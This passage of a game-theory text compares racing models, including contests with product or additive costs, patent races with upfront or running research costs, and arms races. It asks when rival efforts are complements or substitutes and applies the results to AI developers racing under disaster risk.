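If the rival moves from 0.5 to 1, the best reply rises from 0.5 to 0.62 in the product race and falls to 0.41 in the race with an additive cost. For a racer still at 0.5, the rival's move lowers the chance of winning from a half to a third, and the gain in that chance per unit of extra effort from 0.50 to 0.44. With an additive cost, a unit of effort still costs 0.50, which is now more than the gain, so the racer slows down. In the product race, a small increase in effort sacrifices a fixed percentage of the expected prize. The expected prize has shrunk by a third, so the cost of effort, measured as a chance of winning, has also fallen by a third, to 0.33. This is less than the gain of 0.44,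 so the racer speeds up.

The two races thus differ in substance, and no relabeling of efforts or payoffs turns one into the other. A risk to the prize deters a racer less when it is likely to lose, because it has little to protect, but its payroll and computing bills stay the same.

The difference form gives the same split between product and additive payoffs. Let $F$ be logistic, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-2(x-y)})$, and compare the product payoff $p\,e^{-x^2}$ with the additive payoff $p - x^2/2$. Both races again have an equilibrium at $x = y = 0.5$. If the rival raises $y$ from 0.5 to 1, the best reply rises to 0.66 under the product payoff and falls to 0.33 under the additive payoff.

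The form of cost also changes how a policy aimed at one racer affects the other. In the next table, the policy doubles or halves player 1's cost of speed in the two ratio races. This cost is the rate at which speed reduces the prize in the product race, and the unit cost in the additive race.

| Player 1's cost of speed | Efforts of players 1 and 2, product payoff | Efforts of players 1 and 2, additive cost |
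|---|---|---|
| doubled | 0.29 and 0.41 | 0.22 and 0.44 |
| unchanged | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| halved | 0.83 and 0.59 | 0.89 and 0.44 |

In the product race, player 2 speeds up or slows down with player 1, as the theorem on supermodular games requires. In the additive race, player 2 slows down whether the policy hinders or helps player 1. Hindering player 1 lets player 2 win with less effort, while a subsidy puts player 1 so far ahead that player 2 partly gives up.

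With a product payoff, a larger prize changes no best reply, because the percentage gains and losses stay the same. With an additive cost, doubling the prize doubles the equilibrium efforts in this example. A government that cuts the rewards of winning would therefore slow the race with the additive cost but not the one with the product payoff.

For identical racers, the additive race still has some of the guarantees of a supermodular game. No best reply exceeds 0.5, and an effort of 0.5 beats every higher effort against any rival, so rational players never go above it. Up to that point both best replies rise. If efforts also have some small positive minimum, repeated elimination raises the lower bound until only 0.5 remains. (The minimum is necessary because against a wholly idle rival any effort, however small, wins for certain, and there is no smallest positive number.)

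Real developers face both kinds of cost. Adding a small resource cost of $0.1x$ to the product race lowers the equilibrium effort to about 0.39, and near that equilibrium each developer's best reply still rises with the rival's effort. But the best reply now peaks at 0.46, when the rival's effort is about 1.25, and then falls. As in the Cournot market with log-convex demand, a small additive cost has little effect until the rival has taken most of the revenue.

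### What the loser keeps

Losing a race rarely means losing everything. A firm that comes second may still have customers, and a country that comes second still wants to exist. Suppose the winner gets a prize worth 1 and the loser a share $b$ of it, between 0 and 1, and that both depend on avoiding disaster. The payoff is

$$u_1 = \left[\,b + (1-b)\,\frac{x}{x+y}\right]s(x) = \frac{x+by}{x+y}\;s(x).$$

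The condition that follows is a calculation made here for the ratio form, not a result taken from the literature. The logarithm of the payoff is $\log(x+by) - \log(x+y) + \log s(x)$, so its cross-partial is

$$\frac{1}{(x+y)^2} - \frac{b}{(x+by)^2}.$$

This is nonnegative when $x + by \ge \sqrt{b}\,(x+y)$. Collecting terms gives $x(1-\sqrt b) \ge \sqrt b\,(1-\sqrt b)\,y$, and dividing by $1-\sqrt b$ gives

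$$\frac{x}{y} \;\ge\; \sqrt{b}.$$

If the loser keeps a quarter of the prize, the boundary is at half the rival's effort, or a one-in-three chance of winning. A racer above the boundary speeds up when its rival does, while a racer below it slows down. If the loser gets nothing, the boundary is at zero and efforts are complements everywhere. As the loser's share $b$ approaches 1, the boundary approaches equal efforts, which is where it lies when cost is additive.

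The additive race is the limiting case. When $b$ is close to 1, $\log[\,b + (1-b)p\,]$ is approximately $(1-b)p$ plus a constant, so the log payoff is approximately a prize of $1-b$ times the win probability, minus the cost $-\log s(x)$, up to that constant. Speed puts at risk a payoff that the racer would mostly keep even if it lost the race, so the expected loss from a disaster hardly depends on its chance of winning. Disaster risk can therefore act much like a bill for computing power when the race is over a small part of what the racers have.

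Take $b = 1/4$ and $s(x) = e^{-x}$. Each racer's equilibrium effort is 0.3, down from 0.5 when the loser gets nothing. The best reply rises to a peak of one third when the rival's effort is two thirds, then falls, reaching zero when the rival's effort is 3. Two identical racers never get near the range where the best reply falls, because no effort above one third is rational. A racer for whom speed is much more dangerous than it is for its rival may well end up in that range.

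More racers make the condition harder to meet. The derivation still holds when $y$ is the total effort of all rivals, but in a symmetric race among $n$ players each player's effort is only $1/(n-1)$ of that total. Best replies therefore rise near the symmetric equilibrium only if $b$ is below $1/(n-1)^2$, which is a quarter with three racers and a ninth with four. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* implies the same boundary for its logistic contest. For two racers and a logistic $F$ of unit scale, the boundary is an effort lag of $-\tfrac12\log b$, or about 0.69 when the loser keeps a quarter.

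### Whose disaster counts

So far the survival factor has depended only on a racer's own speed, but a model can include disaster in other ways. In the table, $s(x)$ and $s(y)$ are the chances that player 1's and player 2's systems avoid disaster, and $b$ is again the loser's share.

| What destroys player 1's payoff | Player 1's payoff | Product form? |
|---|---|---|
| a disaster of its own | $[\,b+(1-b)p\,]\,s(x)$ | yes |
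| a disaster at either developer | $[\,b+(1-b)p\,]\,s(x)\,s(y)$ | yes |
| a disaster at the winner | $p\,s(x) + b(1-p)\,s(y)$ | only if $b=0$ |

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) treats risk as purely private to isolate individual incentives, but acknowledges that many real safety failures also harm others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* instead multiplies each developer's payoff by every developer's chance of survival.

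The extra factor $s(y)$ leaves player 1's best reply unchanged, and the condition $x/y \ge \sqrt b$ still applies. In the race with $s(x) = e^{-x}$ and nothing for the loser, both players choose 0.5 with or without this factor. But a given player's payoff has a 61 percent chance of surviving if only that player's system can cause a disaster, and a 37 percent chance if either system can. Best replies alone therefore don't show how much harm the racers do to each other.

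With private risk, the payoff keeps its product form only if one racer's failure doesn't help the other. Suppose that a survivor wins by default when its rival fails, and that the loser gets nothing. Player 1's payoff is then $s(x)\,[1 - s(y)(1-p)]$. With the ratio form and $s(x) = e^{-x}$, the equilibrium effort is about 0.30 each, and if the rival doubles its effort, player 1's best reply falls to 0.17. A fast rival is likely to fail, so player 1 does better to slow down and wait. The default rule turns the efforts from complements into substitutes, although the win probability and the survival function are the same as before.

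The third row of the table describes a race in which only the winner's system is powerful enough to be dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) combines this kind of risk with a logistic win probability, and the winner's safety policy determines the chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the loser gets nothing, the payoff is $p\,s(x)$, as with private risk. If the loser keeps a share, the payoff is a sum of two terms, and its logarithm no longer separates into $\log p + \log s(x)$.

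For the ratio form, the plain cross-partial still gives a clear answer. The payoff is $[x\,s(x) + b\,y\,s(y)]/(x+y)$. At an interior best reply, the first-order condition reduces the sign of the cross-partial to the sign of

$$-\frac{x^2 s'(x)}{y} - b\,y\,s'(y),$$

which is positive because $s$ falls as speed rises. Efforts are therefore complements around a best reply for any loser's share, even though the payoff has lost its product form. The next table uses $b = 1/4$ and $s(x) = e^{-x}$.

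| Rival's effort | Best reply if either system can cause disaster | Best reply if only the winner's can |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| 2.00 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

When only the winner's system can cause disaster, a faster rival is more dangerous if it wins, so losing is worth less to player 1, who has more reason to win. When either system can cause disaster, the rival's speed reduces the value of winning and of losing by the same percentage, so player 1 doesn't have this extra reason to win.

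The risk to everyone may instead depend only on the fastest developer's speed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a hazard of this kind. In a one-shot version, the survival factor is $s(\max(x,y))$. Speeding up from 1 to 2 adds risk if the rival is at 1 but none if the rival is already at 2. The factor therefore has increasing differences in logarithms and strengthens complementarity. A survival factor that is a product of one term per racer neither strengthens nor weakens complementarity, because each racer's speed lowers it by the same percentage however fast the other is going.

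### Contests whose best replies rise and then fall

Additive costs are standard in contest models, so many of them have best replies that rise over one range and fall over another. Modelers used to study these contests by differentiating first-order conditions. Gama and Rietzke (2019), in *Monotone comparative statics in games with non-monotonic best-replies*, instead apply Topkis's method, using only the part of the best reply where an equilibrium can lie.

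They consider $n$ identical players. A player's effort produces "force", and its chance of winning is its own force $x$ divided by $R + x + y$, where $y$ is the total force of its rivals. The constant $R$ allows for the possibility that nobody wins. The payoff is

$$\frac{x}{R+x+y}\,V - \kappa(x),$$

where $\kappa(x)$ is the cost of producing force $x$. It may include start-up costs, and force may become cheaper with scale. Gama and Rietzke show that for $x'' > x'$ and $y'' > y'$, the payoff has decreasing differences if $x''x' < (y''+R)(y'+R)$ and increasing differences if the inequality goes the other way. The boundary is the line $x = y + R$, on which a player has exactly an even chance of winning. A player's best reply falls as long as it stays below the line and rises as long as it stays above.

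In a symmetric equilibrium each player's force is $x = y/(n-1)$. When $R > 0$, this point lies below the boundary, because identical players cannot each have a better than even chance of winning. Below the boundary the best reply decreases in $y$ while the line $x = y/(n-1)$ increases, so they cross at most once. There is therefore at most one symmetric equilibrium, regardless of the best reply's shape above the boundary.

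The same picture yields comparative statics. An additional player lowers the slope of the equilibrium line, so each player's force falls or stays the same, the combined force of its rivals rises or stays the same, and no player's payoff increases. A larger prize or a lower marginal cost shifts the best reply upwards and raises everyone's force. A higher $R$, which makes it more likely that nobody wins, lowers both force and payoffs. These changes affect all players equally, and because the players are identical, none can be crowded out by a rival who responds more strongly. The method does not give comparative statics for a subsidy to one player.

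A larger prize needn't make the players better off. In one of Gama and Rietzke's examples, there are two players, $R$ is zero, and the cost of force $x$ is $x$ up to $x = 1$ and $3x^{1/3} - 2$ beyond that, so marginal cost falls once $x$ exceeds 1. For prizes $V$ between 4 and 8, each player's equilibrium force is $(V/4)^3$ and its payoff is $2 - V/4$. Doubling the prize from 4 to 8 multiplies force by eight and reduces each player's payoff from 1 to 0. Nti (1997) had shown that payoffs rise with the prize when returns to effort diminish. Here each player increases its force so much that the added cost exceeds the gain in expected winnings.

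Two players with $R = 0$ are a special case because the equilibrium line coincides with the boundary. The two ratio contestants with additive costs above are an example, and their best replies are flat at the equilibrium. In this case there can be up to two symmetric equilibria, but only one if the cost of force is differentiable. The comparative statics still hold for the smallest and largest equilibria.

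None of this proves that an equilibrium exists. For that, Gama and Rietzke use the equivalence with a Cournot market whose inverse demand is $V/(R+z)$, and apply results by Amir and Lambson. The sign of

$$\frac{V}{(R+z)^2} + \kappa''(x)$$

decides the matter. If it is always positive, there is exactly one equilibrium, it is symmetric, and total force does not fall as players join. If it is always negative, which requires a positive $R$ and strongly increasing returns, there is always an equilibrium in which one player competes and the others do nothing. Symmetric equilibria may exist as well, but in those, adding players lowers total force or leaves it unchanged, because each player works at a smaller and less efficient scale.

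The method also works for other Cournot markets in which both global tests of demand fail. Gama and Rietzke replace Novshek's condition by

$$P'(z) + \frac{z}{n_0}P''(z) < 0$$

for some number of firms $n_0$. This makes best replies fall only where a firm's output is small relative to its rivals', but a symmetric equilibrium with $n_0$ or more firms always lies in that region. For the log-convex demand $P = (1+z)^{-4}$, the condition holds from five firms upwards. Beyond that number, entry never raises output per firm, for any cost function that keeps outputs finite and allows a symmetric equilibrium.

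## Patent races and the timing of research costs

A patent race lasts until one firm finishes, so a model of it must specify when the firms pay for their research. They may pay once, at the start, or keep paying until the race ends. The timing can determine whether a firm speeds up or slows down when its rival gets faster.

### From arrival rates to a payoff

In the standard model, a firm's effort determines its hazard rate $h$, the chance per unit of time that it finishes, given that it hasn't finished yet. A firm with a rate of 2 per decade takes five years on average. Let $a$ be the rival's rate (or the sum of all rivals' rates if there are several), $r$ the discount rate, and $V$ the prize for finishing first.

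If rates are constant and the firms' luck is independent, the chance that nobody has finished by time $t$ is $e^{-(h+a)t}$. The firm then finishes in the next short interval $dt$ with probability $h\,dt$, and a prize won at time $t$ is worth $Ve^{-rt}$ at the start. Adding up over all dates gives the expected prize,

$$\int_0^\infty V e^{-rt}\,h\,e^{-(h+a)t}\,dt \;=\; \frac{Vh}{r+h+a}.$$

When $r = 0$, the formula is again that of the ratio contest, $V$ times the firm's share of the total rate. A positive $r$ enters the formula in the same place as $a$, so impatience has the same effect as an additional rival.

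If a firm spends $c$ per unit of time on research until somebody finishes, its expected discounted cost is $c/(r+h+a)$, by the same kind of integral. The fraction $1/(r+h+a)$ is the expected discounted length of the race.

The exponential distribution is memoryless, so a firm that has worked for years without success is no closer to finishing than one that has just begun. As Doraszelski (2003) points out, this makes everything a firm has learned from past research irrelevant to its current effort. The assumption simplifies the algebra, and it also means that a firm whose rivals keep their research rates constant has no reason to change its own during the race.

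### Paying in advance

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, let each firm make a single payment that fixes its rate for the whole race. In his notation the firm chooses spending $x$, which buys a rate $h(x)$, and $V$ is a perpetual flow of rewards, so the prize is worth $V/r$. Writing $V$ for the prize itself and $c(h)$ for the spending that buys rate $h$, the payoff is

$$\frac{Vh}{r+h+a} - c(h), \qquad\text{with cross-partial}\qquad \frac{V\,[\,h-(r+a)\,]}{(r+h+a)^3}.$$

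The cross-partial is positive only if the firm's hazard rate $h$ exceeds the sum of its rivals' combined hazard rate $a$ and the discount rate. In a symmetric equilibrium with two or more firms, $a$ is at least as large as $h$, so with any positive discount rate the cross-partial is negative and the firms' hazard rates are substitutes at that equilibrium. Consistent with this, Loury found that each firm invests less as the number of firms grows.

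A firm with a large enough cost advantage can still fall on the other side of the boundary, like the favorite in a one-shot contest with additive costs.

### Paying until somebody wins

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, a reformulation of Loury's model, let the firms pay for research continuously until one of them succeeds. They also include a fixed cost $F$ paid at the start, which can wait for a moment. Without it the payoff is

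$$\frac{Vh - c(h)}{r+h+a}.$$

Wherever this is positive, its logarithm is $\log(Vh - c(h)) - \log(r+h+a)$. The rival's rate appears only in the second term, so the cross-partial of the logarithm is

$$\frac{1}{(r+h+a)^2} > 0.$$

Rates are therefore complements for any cost function and any discount rate, whether firms are fast or slow. Because a firm's payoff depends on its rivals only through the sum of their rates, the same expression applies to each rival, and the test doesn't depend on the number of firms. Lee and Wilde derived the rising best reply from the first-order condition, which relies on the curvature of $h(x)$ at the optimum. The log test doesn't need that curvature, so it also covers research with increasing returns over some range.

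The restriction to positive payoffs matters little in this race. Whether a rate loses money depends on $Vh - c(h)$, which doesn't contain the rival's rate, so a firm can discard the loss-making rates whatever its rival does. In a Cournot market, whether an output is profitable can depend on the rival's output.

The plain cross-partial would have given a less clear answer because its sign depends on the rate. With $r + a = 1$ and the made-up values $V = 4$ and $c(h) = h^2/2$, which the examples below also use, it is negative for rates below 0.8 and positive above. The best reply is 2, well inside the positive region.

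| $r+a$ | Best rate, costs running until somebody wins | Best rate, costs paid in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.47 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 2.93 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 3.31 | 0.45 |

Only the directions of change in the two columns are comparable. The running-cost firm is always faster because a cost of $h^2/2$ per unit of time over a short race adds up to less than $h^2/2$ paid at once. Its best rate keeps rising towards 4, while the best rate of the firm that pays in advance peaks at $r + a = 1$ and then declines.

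### What a firm gives up by winning

The running-cost firm's first-order condition has a simple form. Writing $u$ for the value of being in the race, it is

$$c'(h) = V - u .$$

A firm that finishes receives $V$ but gives up $u$, the value of still being in the race, so its gain from finishing a little sooner is $V - u$. A faster rival lowers $u$, which raises this gain and leads the firm to work faster.

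The length of the race does not appear in this condition because it affects costs and benefits equally. If a rival is likely to finish soon, an extra unit of speed has less time to produce a success, but the firm also pays for it over less time.

A firm that paid in advance doesn't get that saving. Its marginal benefit, the expected length of the race multiplied by the gain from finishing, has to cover the full cost of the extra speed. Suppose the firm's rate is 1 and $r+a$ rises from 1 to 2. The gain from finishing rises from 2 to 2.67, but the expected length of the race falls from $1/2$ to $1/3$. Their product falls from 1 to 0.89, while the marginal cost is still 1, so the firm slows down.

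The difference also appears in equilibrium. In the next table, time is in decades and $r = 1$, roughly a discount rate of 10 percent a year.

| Number of firms | Rate per firm, running costs | Average wait | Rate per firm, costs in advance | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 5.0 years | 1.00 | 10.0 years |
| 2 | 2.91 | 1.7 years | 0.94 | 5.3 years |
| 3 | 3.29 | 1.0 years | 0.85 | 3.9 years |
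| 4 | 3.47 | 0.7 years | 0.78 | 3.2 years |

More firms bring the discovery forward in both models, even though each firm does less in Loury's. Lee (1978), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Research and Development*, a thesis by one of the two authors of the reformulation, attributes the opposite movements in effort per firm to the timing of costs and calls the conclusions "highly sensitive to the cost assumption". (Lee's summary of Loury's 1976 working paper has entry delaying the discovery, which is the reverse of what happens in the table.)

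The two races differ in the same way when a policy targets only one firm. Suppose a regulator doubles the research costs of one of two firms. In the running-cost race, that firm slows from 2.91 to 1.63 and its rival slows from 2.91 to 2.66. In the race with costs paid in advance, the targeted firm slows from 0.94 to 0.60, but its rival speeds up from 0.94 to 0.97.

Some conclusions hold in both models. Lee reports that expected profits fall as firms enter, and that competing firms invest more in total than a single owner of the same projects would. Each firm ignores the loss its own speed causes the others, and that loss exists whether they respond by speeding up or slowing down.

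### The entry fee

Lee and Wilde's fixed cost $F$ affects whether a firm takes part, but not its best rate if it does. In the example, the value of being in the race is 2 when $r+a = 1$ and falls as rivals get faster. With $F = 1$, the firm's best rate rises with $r+a$ to 3 at $r+a = 4.5$, then drops to zero because the value of being in the race falls below $F$.

A best reply that drops like this is incompatible with increasing differences, in logarithms or otherwise. Once firms have paid the fee, they play a game of complements, but their entry decisions behave like substitutes. With $r = 1$, this example can support two firms but not three, since a third would reduce the value of taking part to 0.71. A model that fixes the number of firms therefore omits how speed deters rivals from entering.

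### Reinganum's race

Milgrom and Roberts use a patent race to show why the theory should cover transformed payoffs. They state that the race in Reinganum's *Dynamic games of innovation* (1981) is not supermodular but becomes so when one takes the logarithms of the payoffs, so all their results about equilibrium, learning and policy apply to it.

The reason can be reconstructed from the payoff in a closely related paper, Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*. Her firms spend on research only while nobody has succeeded, as in Lee and Wilde, but they abandon the project at a final date $T$. Suppose for simplicity that each firm keeps its rate constant and discounts prize and costs alike. The payoff is then

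$$\bigl(Vh - c(h)\bigr)\int_0^T e^{-(r+a+h)t}\,dt .$$

The integral is the discounted length of the race, cut off at $T$, and depends on the rates only through their sum. The second derivative of its logarithm is the variance of $t$ when each date has weight $e^{-(r+a+h)t}$, which is never negative. The integral is therefore log-convex in $a + h$, the condition for efforts that enter through a sum to be complements. Without the logarithm, the test fails at low rates for the same reason as in the race without a deadline.

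In Reinganum's 1982 paper, firms may also vary their research rates over time, and the prize is constant in present value. This version no longer factors into a product, but the argument about what a firm gives up by winning still works. Let $w$ be the present value of still being in the race at a given date, and $P$ that of the patent. At each date the firm raises its rate until the discounted marginal cost equals $P - w$ times the resulting increase in its chance of success. If rivals plan to work faster from then on, $w$ falls, so the firm works faster too. Reinganum finds that with perfect patent protection, each firm does more research when it has more rivals, and effort increases over time.

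With imitation, she finds, more rivals may mean less research. In the simpler model, we can calculate exactly when this happens. Suppose that a rival's success pays the loser an amount $L$. The payoff becomes $u = (Vh + La - c(h))/(r+h+a)$, and its derivative with respect to $a$ is $(L-u)/(r+h+a)$, so a faster rival moves the value of the race towards $L$. If $L$ is less than the project would be worth with no rivals, this value falls and the firm speeds up; if $L is more, the value rises and the firm slows down. In the example with $r = 1$, the project alone is worth 2, so the boundary is $L = 2$, which is half the prize.

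Lee called the winner-take-all assumption "clearly unrealistic". This calculation suggests that rates can remain complements without it, provided that coming second is worse than having faced no rivals.

### When the bills stop

The sign of the best reply's slope depends on whether a rival's victory ends the firm's spending, rather than on the usual distinction between sunk and running costs. Suppose a firm keeps paying until it finishes its own project, even if a rival has already won. Its cost is then $c(h)/(r+h)$, which doesn't depend on $a$, so the cross-partial of its payoff is the same as in Loury's model. The rates are therefore substitutes near a symmetric equilibrium, even though the firm pays a running cost.

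Developing AI involves both upfront and running costs. Building a data center that can only be used for training is an upfront cost. Computing power rented by the hour is a running cost of the race, which ends if a rival wins. So are the salaries of researchers whom the developer would move to other work after losing. A contract can turn a running cost into an upfront one, since a rental agreement that binds the developer for five years is an upfront cost in any race shorter than that.

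Chips are harder to place. In the scenario that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses, a laboratory's installed computing power doubles every six months whatever the laboratory does, and at full speed half of it goes to research on stronger models. The rest serves customers and safety research. With hardware like this, the purchase is sunk, but speed still has a running cost, because every chip assigned to research could have served a paying customer. If the laboratory moves the chips back to customers when the race ends, its costs follow Lee and Wilde's pattern even though it bought every chip years before. (The paper itself leaves customer revenue out of the payoff, so its laboratories don't bear this cost.)

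Total capital spending therefore can't settle which model fits. One would have to know how much of the extra cost of going faster a developer would still bear after a rival had won. How much is too much also depends on the number of racers. Suppose that a rate $h$ requires a payment in advance and a running cost, both proportional to $h^2$, so that the payoff is

$$\frac{Vh - k h^2/2}{r+h+a} - \frac{m h^2}{2}.$$

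Let $q = h/(r+h+a)$, which is the firm's chance of winning, reduced for delay. Combining the first-order condition with the cross-partial shows that, for $q$ below one half, the best reply rises when

$$\frac{\text{cost paid in advance}}{\text{total expected cost}} \;<\; \frac{q}{2-3q},$$

where the total discounts later payments. With $q$ at one half or above, it rises whenever there is any running cost at all.

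For two identical developers who hardly discount the future, $q$ is close to one half, and rates are complements unless nearly all the cost falls in advance. With three developers, rates are complements only if less than about one third of the total cost falls in advance, and with four the limit is about one fifth. Heavier discounting lowers the limit further. Rates could therefore be complements in a race between two leading laboratories and become substitutes once two more caught up, even if the mix of costs stayed the same.

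The quadratic cost is only an example, but the scenario in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* has similar curvature, since quadrupling the computing power for research doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. Together with that paper's assumption of three laboratories, this would put the dividing line at about one third. These are assumptions for a scenario, however, and the mix of costs at actual developers could fall on either side of the line.

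Financing may matter as well as the timing of costs. Lin (2022) models a research race between two firms in which either may be short of funds. A firm does more research when a rival with ample funds does more, but if the rival is financially constrained, the firm's research rises and then falls as that rival's research increases.

All the classic models also leave out leads, which AI developers plainly have. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* argues that when past research has no effect on the current chance of discovery, the contest isn't really a race, because no firm can pull ahead. In some deterministic models that allow leads, even an arbitrarily small one lets the front-runner behave as a monopolist and still shut the others out. The complementarity in Lee and Wilde's model arises among firms that remain equally close to the finish until one reaches it. If progress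 accumulates, a firm's response to a faster rival can also depend on how far behind the firm already is.

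## Which variable the racers are said to choose

The patent-race models above describe a firm by its research rate, but an economist could instead use its budget, its finishing date or its lead over a rival. Some of these descriptions only rename the firm's options, while others change what each firm takes as given about its rival, and so change the game. Either kind of change can turn strategies reported as substitutes into complements, but only a change in the game can affect how the firms behave.

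### The relabeling rule

Let $r(y)$ be player 1's best reply to the rival's effort $y$. Relabel player 1's action as $a = \varphi(x)$ and player 2's as $b = \psi(y)$, where each function is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing and depends only on that player's own action. The players keep the same options and payoffs, and the best reply in the new labels has the slope

$$\frac{da}{db} = \frac{\varphi'(r(y))}{\psi'(y)}\; r'(y).$$

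The slope keeps its sign if both relabelings are increasing. It also keeps its sign if both are decreasing, because the minus signs cancel. If only one is decreasing, the sign flips, which is the order reversal used earlier for duopolies. The cross-partial derivative of the payoff follows the same rule, since relabeling divides it by $\varphi'\psi'$.

In the race with running costs, a firm raised its rate from 2.47 to 2.93 per decade when its rival's rate rose from 1 to 3. The average time each would need working alone fell from 4.0 to 3.4 years for the firm and from 10 to 3.3 years for the rival. The firms' choices are complements if both are measured by speed or both by time. If the firm's speed is compared with the rival's time, the slope is negative, and a careless reader would call the same behavior substitution. The same mistake is easy to make in a model where one player chooses caution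 and the other chooses speed.

Relabeling a variable can change the size of a slope without changing its sign, which can help prove that an equilibrium is unique. Milgrom and Roberts prove uniqueness for some pricing games by choosing a variable for which each player's own choice affects its marginal payoff more than all the rivals' choices together. They use the price itself for logit demand and the logarithm of price for demand with a constant elasticity of substitution.

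Logarithms serve the same purpose in the earlier ratio race with payoff $\frac{x}{x+y}e^{-x}$. When the rival's effort $y$ is 0.01, the best reply has a slope of about 4.5, so the slope doesn't show that the equilibrium is unique. But the first-order condition gives $y = x^2/(1-x)$, so a one percent rise in $y$ raises the best reply by at most half a percent. In logarithms, both best replies therefore have slopes of at most one half and can cross only once at positive efforts.

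### Speed and lead

A lead isn't a relabeling of speed, because it depends on the rival's action too. Take the payoff $F(x-y)\,s(x)$, where $F$ is the chance of winning with a given lead and $s$ is the chance of avoiding disaster. With $F$ log-concave, speeds are complements, as the section on win probabilities showed. Now write the lead as $d = x - y$. The logarithm of the payoff becomes

$$\log F(d) + \log s(d+y), \qquad\text{with cross-partial}\qquad (\log s)''(d+y).$$

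If $s$ is log-concave too, so that each further unit of speed cuts the chance of survival by at least as large a percentage as the one before, this is never positive. The racer's best lead therefore never rises as the rival speeds up. Together, the two results imply that when the rival speeds up, the racer does too, but by no more than the rival did.

With a logistic $F$ of unit scale, $F(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, and $s(x) = e^{-x^2/2}$, the best replies are as follows.

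| Rival's speed | Best speed | Resulting lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | +0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0.77 | −1.23 |

When the rival raises its speed from 0.5 to 1, the racer speeds up by 0.10, so its lead falls by 0.40 instead of 0.5. A modeler who records speeds will therefore report complements, while one who records leads will report substitutes for the same behavior. In general, the slope of the lead is $r'(y) - 1$, so the slopes of speed and lead have opposite signs whenever the racer speeds up in response to its rival, but by less than the rival does.

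The method comes from Amir, who applied it to a monopolist's price and markup. With unit cost $c$, the monopolist earns $(p-c)D(p)$. The cross-partial of log profit in price and cost is $1/(p-c)^2$, which is positive, so the price rises with cost whatever the demand curve. In terms of the markup $m = p - c$, log profit is $\log m + \log D(m+c)$, and its cross-partial in markup and cost is $(\log D)''$. If demand is log-concave, this is negative, so the markup falls as cost rises and the firm passes on only part of the increase. With demand of $12 - p$, a rise in cost from 2 to 4 raises the price from 7 to 8 and cuts the markup from 5 to 4. With demand of $p^{-2}$, which is log-convex, the same rise in cost raises the price from 4 to 8 and the markup from 2 to 4.

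The race has the same structure, with the rival's speed in place of cost and the lead in place of the markup. The borderline case also carries over. If $s(x) = e^{-x/2}$, whose logarithm is linear, the racer's best lead is zero whatever the rival does, so it matches the rival's speed. When both racers are like this, every common speed is an equilibrium. Describing these racers by their leads would be odd, because neither would seem to respond to the other even though they match each other's speed exactly.

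### Stocks of arms and yearly investment

An action with several parts allows another kind of redescription. The one-period arms race of Milgrom and Roberts, with payoff $B(x-y) - C(x)$, is supermodular when the benefit $B$ of a lead is concave. In their many-period version, the stock of arms follows

$$x_t = (1-\delta)\,x_{t-1} + I_t ,$$

where $\delta$ is the rate of depreciation and $I_t$ is investment, which has a convex cost $C(I_t)$. A plan can be written as a list of stocks or as a list of yearly investments, and either list determines the other. Yet the game is supermodular if "higher" means larger stocks, and not if it means more investment each year.

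The relabeling rule doesn't prevent this, because it applies to single numbers, and investment in the second year depends on the stocks in both years. Suppose two plans have the same stock in the second year, but one has more arms in the first. That plan is higher in the stock order, but the investment order doesn't rank the two, because the plan has more investment in the first year and less in the second.

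Two periods are enough to find where the test fails. Let $g = 1-\delta$ be the share of first-year arms that survives, and $\beta$ the weight on the second year. In stocks, country 1's payoff is

$$B(x_1-y_1) - C(x_1) + \beta\bigl[B(x_2-y_2) - C(x_2 - g x_1)\bigr].$$

The cross-partial between a country's own two choices is $\beta g\,C''(x_2 - gx_1)$, which is not negative because $C$ is convex. A country that built more last year needs to buy less this year to reach a given stock, so a further unit costs it less. The cross-partials between own and rival stocks are $-B''$ in the first year, $-\beta B''$ in the second, and zero across years, so the game meets every part of the test.

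Now let the countries' actions be their investments, $I_1, I_2$ for country 1 and $J_1, J_2$ for its rival. The second-year lead is $g(I_1-J_1) + I_2 - J_2$. Writing $B_1''$ and $B_2''$ for the curvature of $B$ at the first-year and second-year leads, the cross-partials are:

| Pair of investments | Cross-partial | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| own year 1, own year 2 | $\beta g B_2''$ | not positive |
| own year 1, rival's year 1 | $-B_1'' - \beta g^2 B_2''$ | not negative |
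| own and rival's, different years | $-\beta g B_2''$ | not negative |
| own year 2, rival's year 2 | $-\beta B_2''$ | not negative |

Only the first row fails the test, because weapons bought this year remain next year and make a further purchase less valuable. The rival's investments pass the test in every combination.

To see the consequences in a numerical example, let $B(d) = kd - d^2/2$, with $k$ large enough that $B$ rises over the relevant range, and $C(I) = I^2/2$. Half of the arms survive the year, and the two years count equally. The table gives the change in country 1's best plan when the rest of the rival's plan stays the same. Country 1 receives the subsidies, which are paid per unit of investment.

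| What changes | Investment, year 1 | Investment, year 2 | Stock, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival invests 1 more in year 1 | +0.53 | +0.12 | +0.38 |
| Rival invests 1 more in year 2 | +0.12 | +0.47 | +0.53 |
| Subsidy of 1 in year 1 | +0.47 | −0.12 | +0.12 |
| Subsidy of 1 in year 2 | −0.12 | +0.53 | +0.47 |
| Subsidy of 1 in both years | +0.35 | +0.41 | +0.59 |

Country 1 invests more in both years whenever the rival does. Solving the first-order conditions for two periods gives the same signs for any smooth concave $B$ and strictly convex $C$, as long as neither year's investment is at its limit. The countries' yearly investments are therefore complements, even though the game fails the test when it is written in terms of investments.

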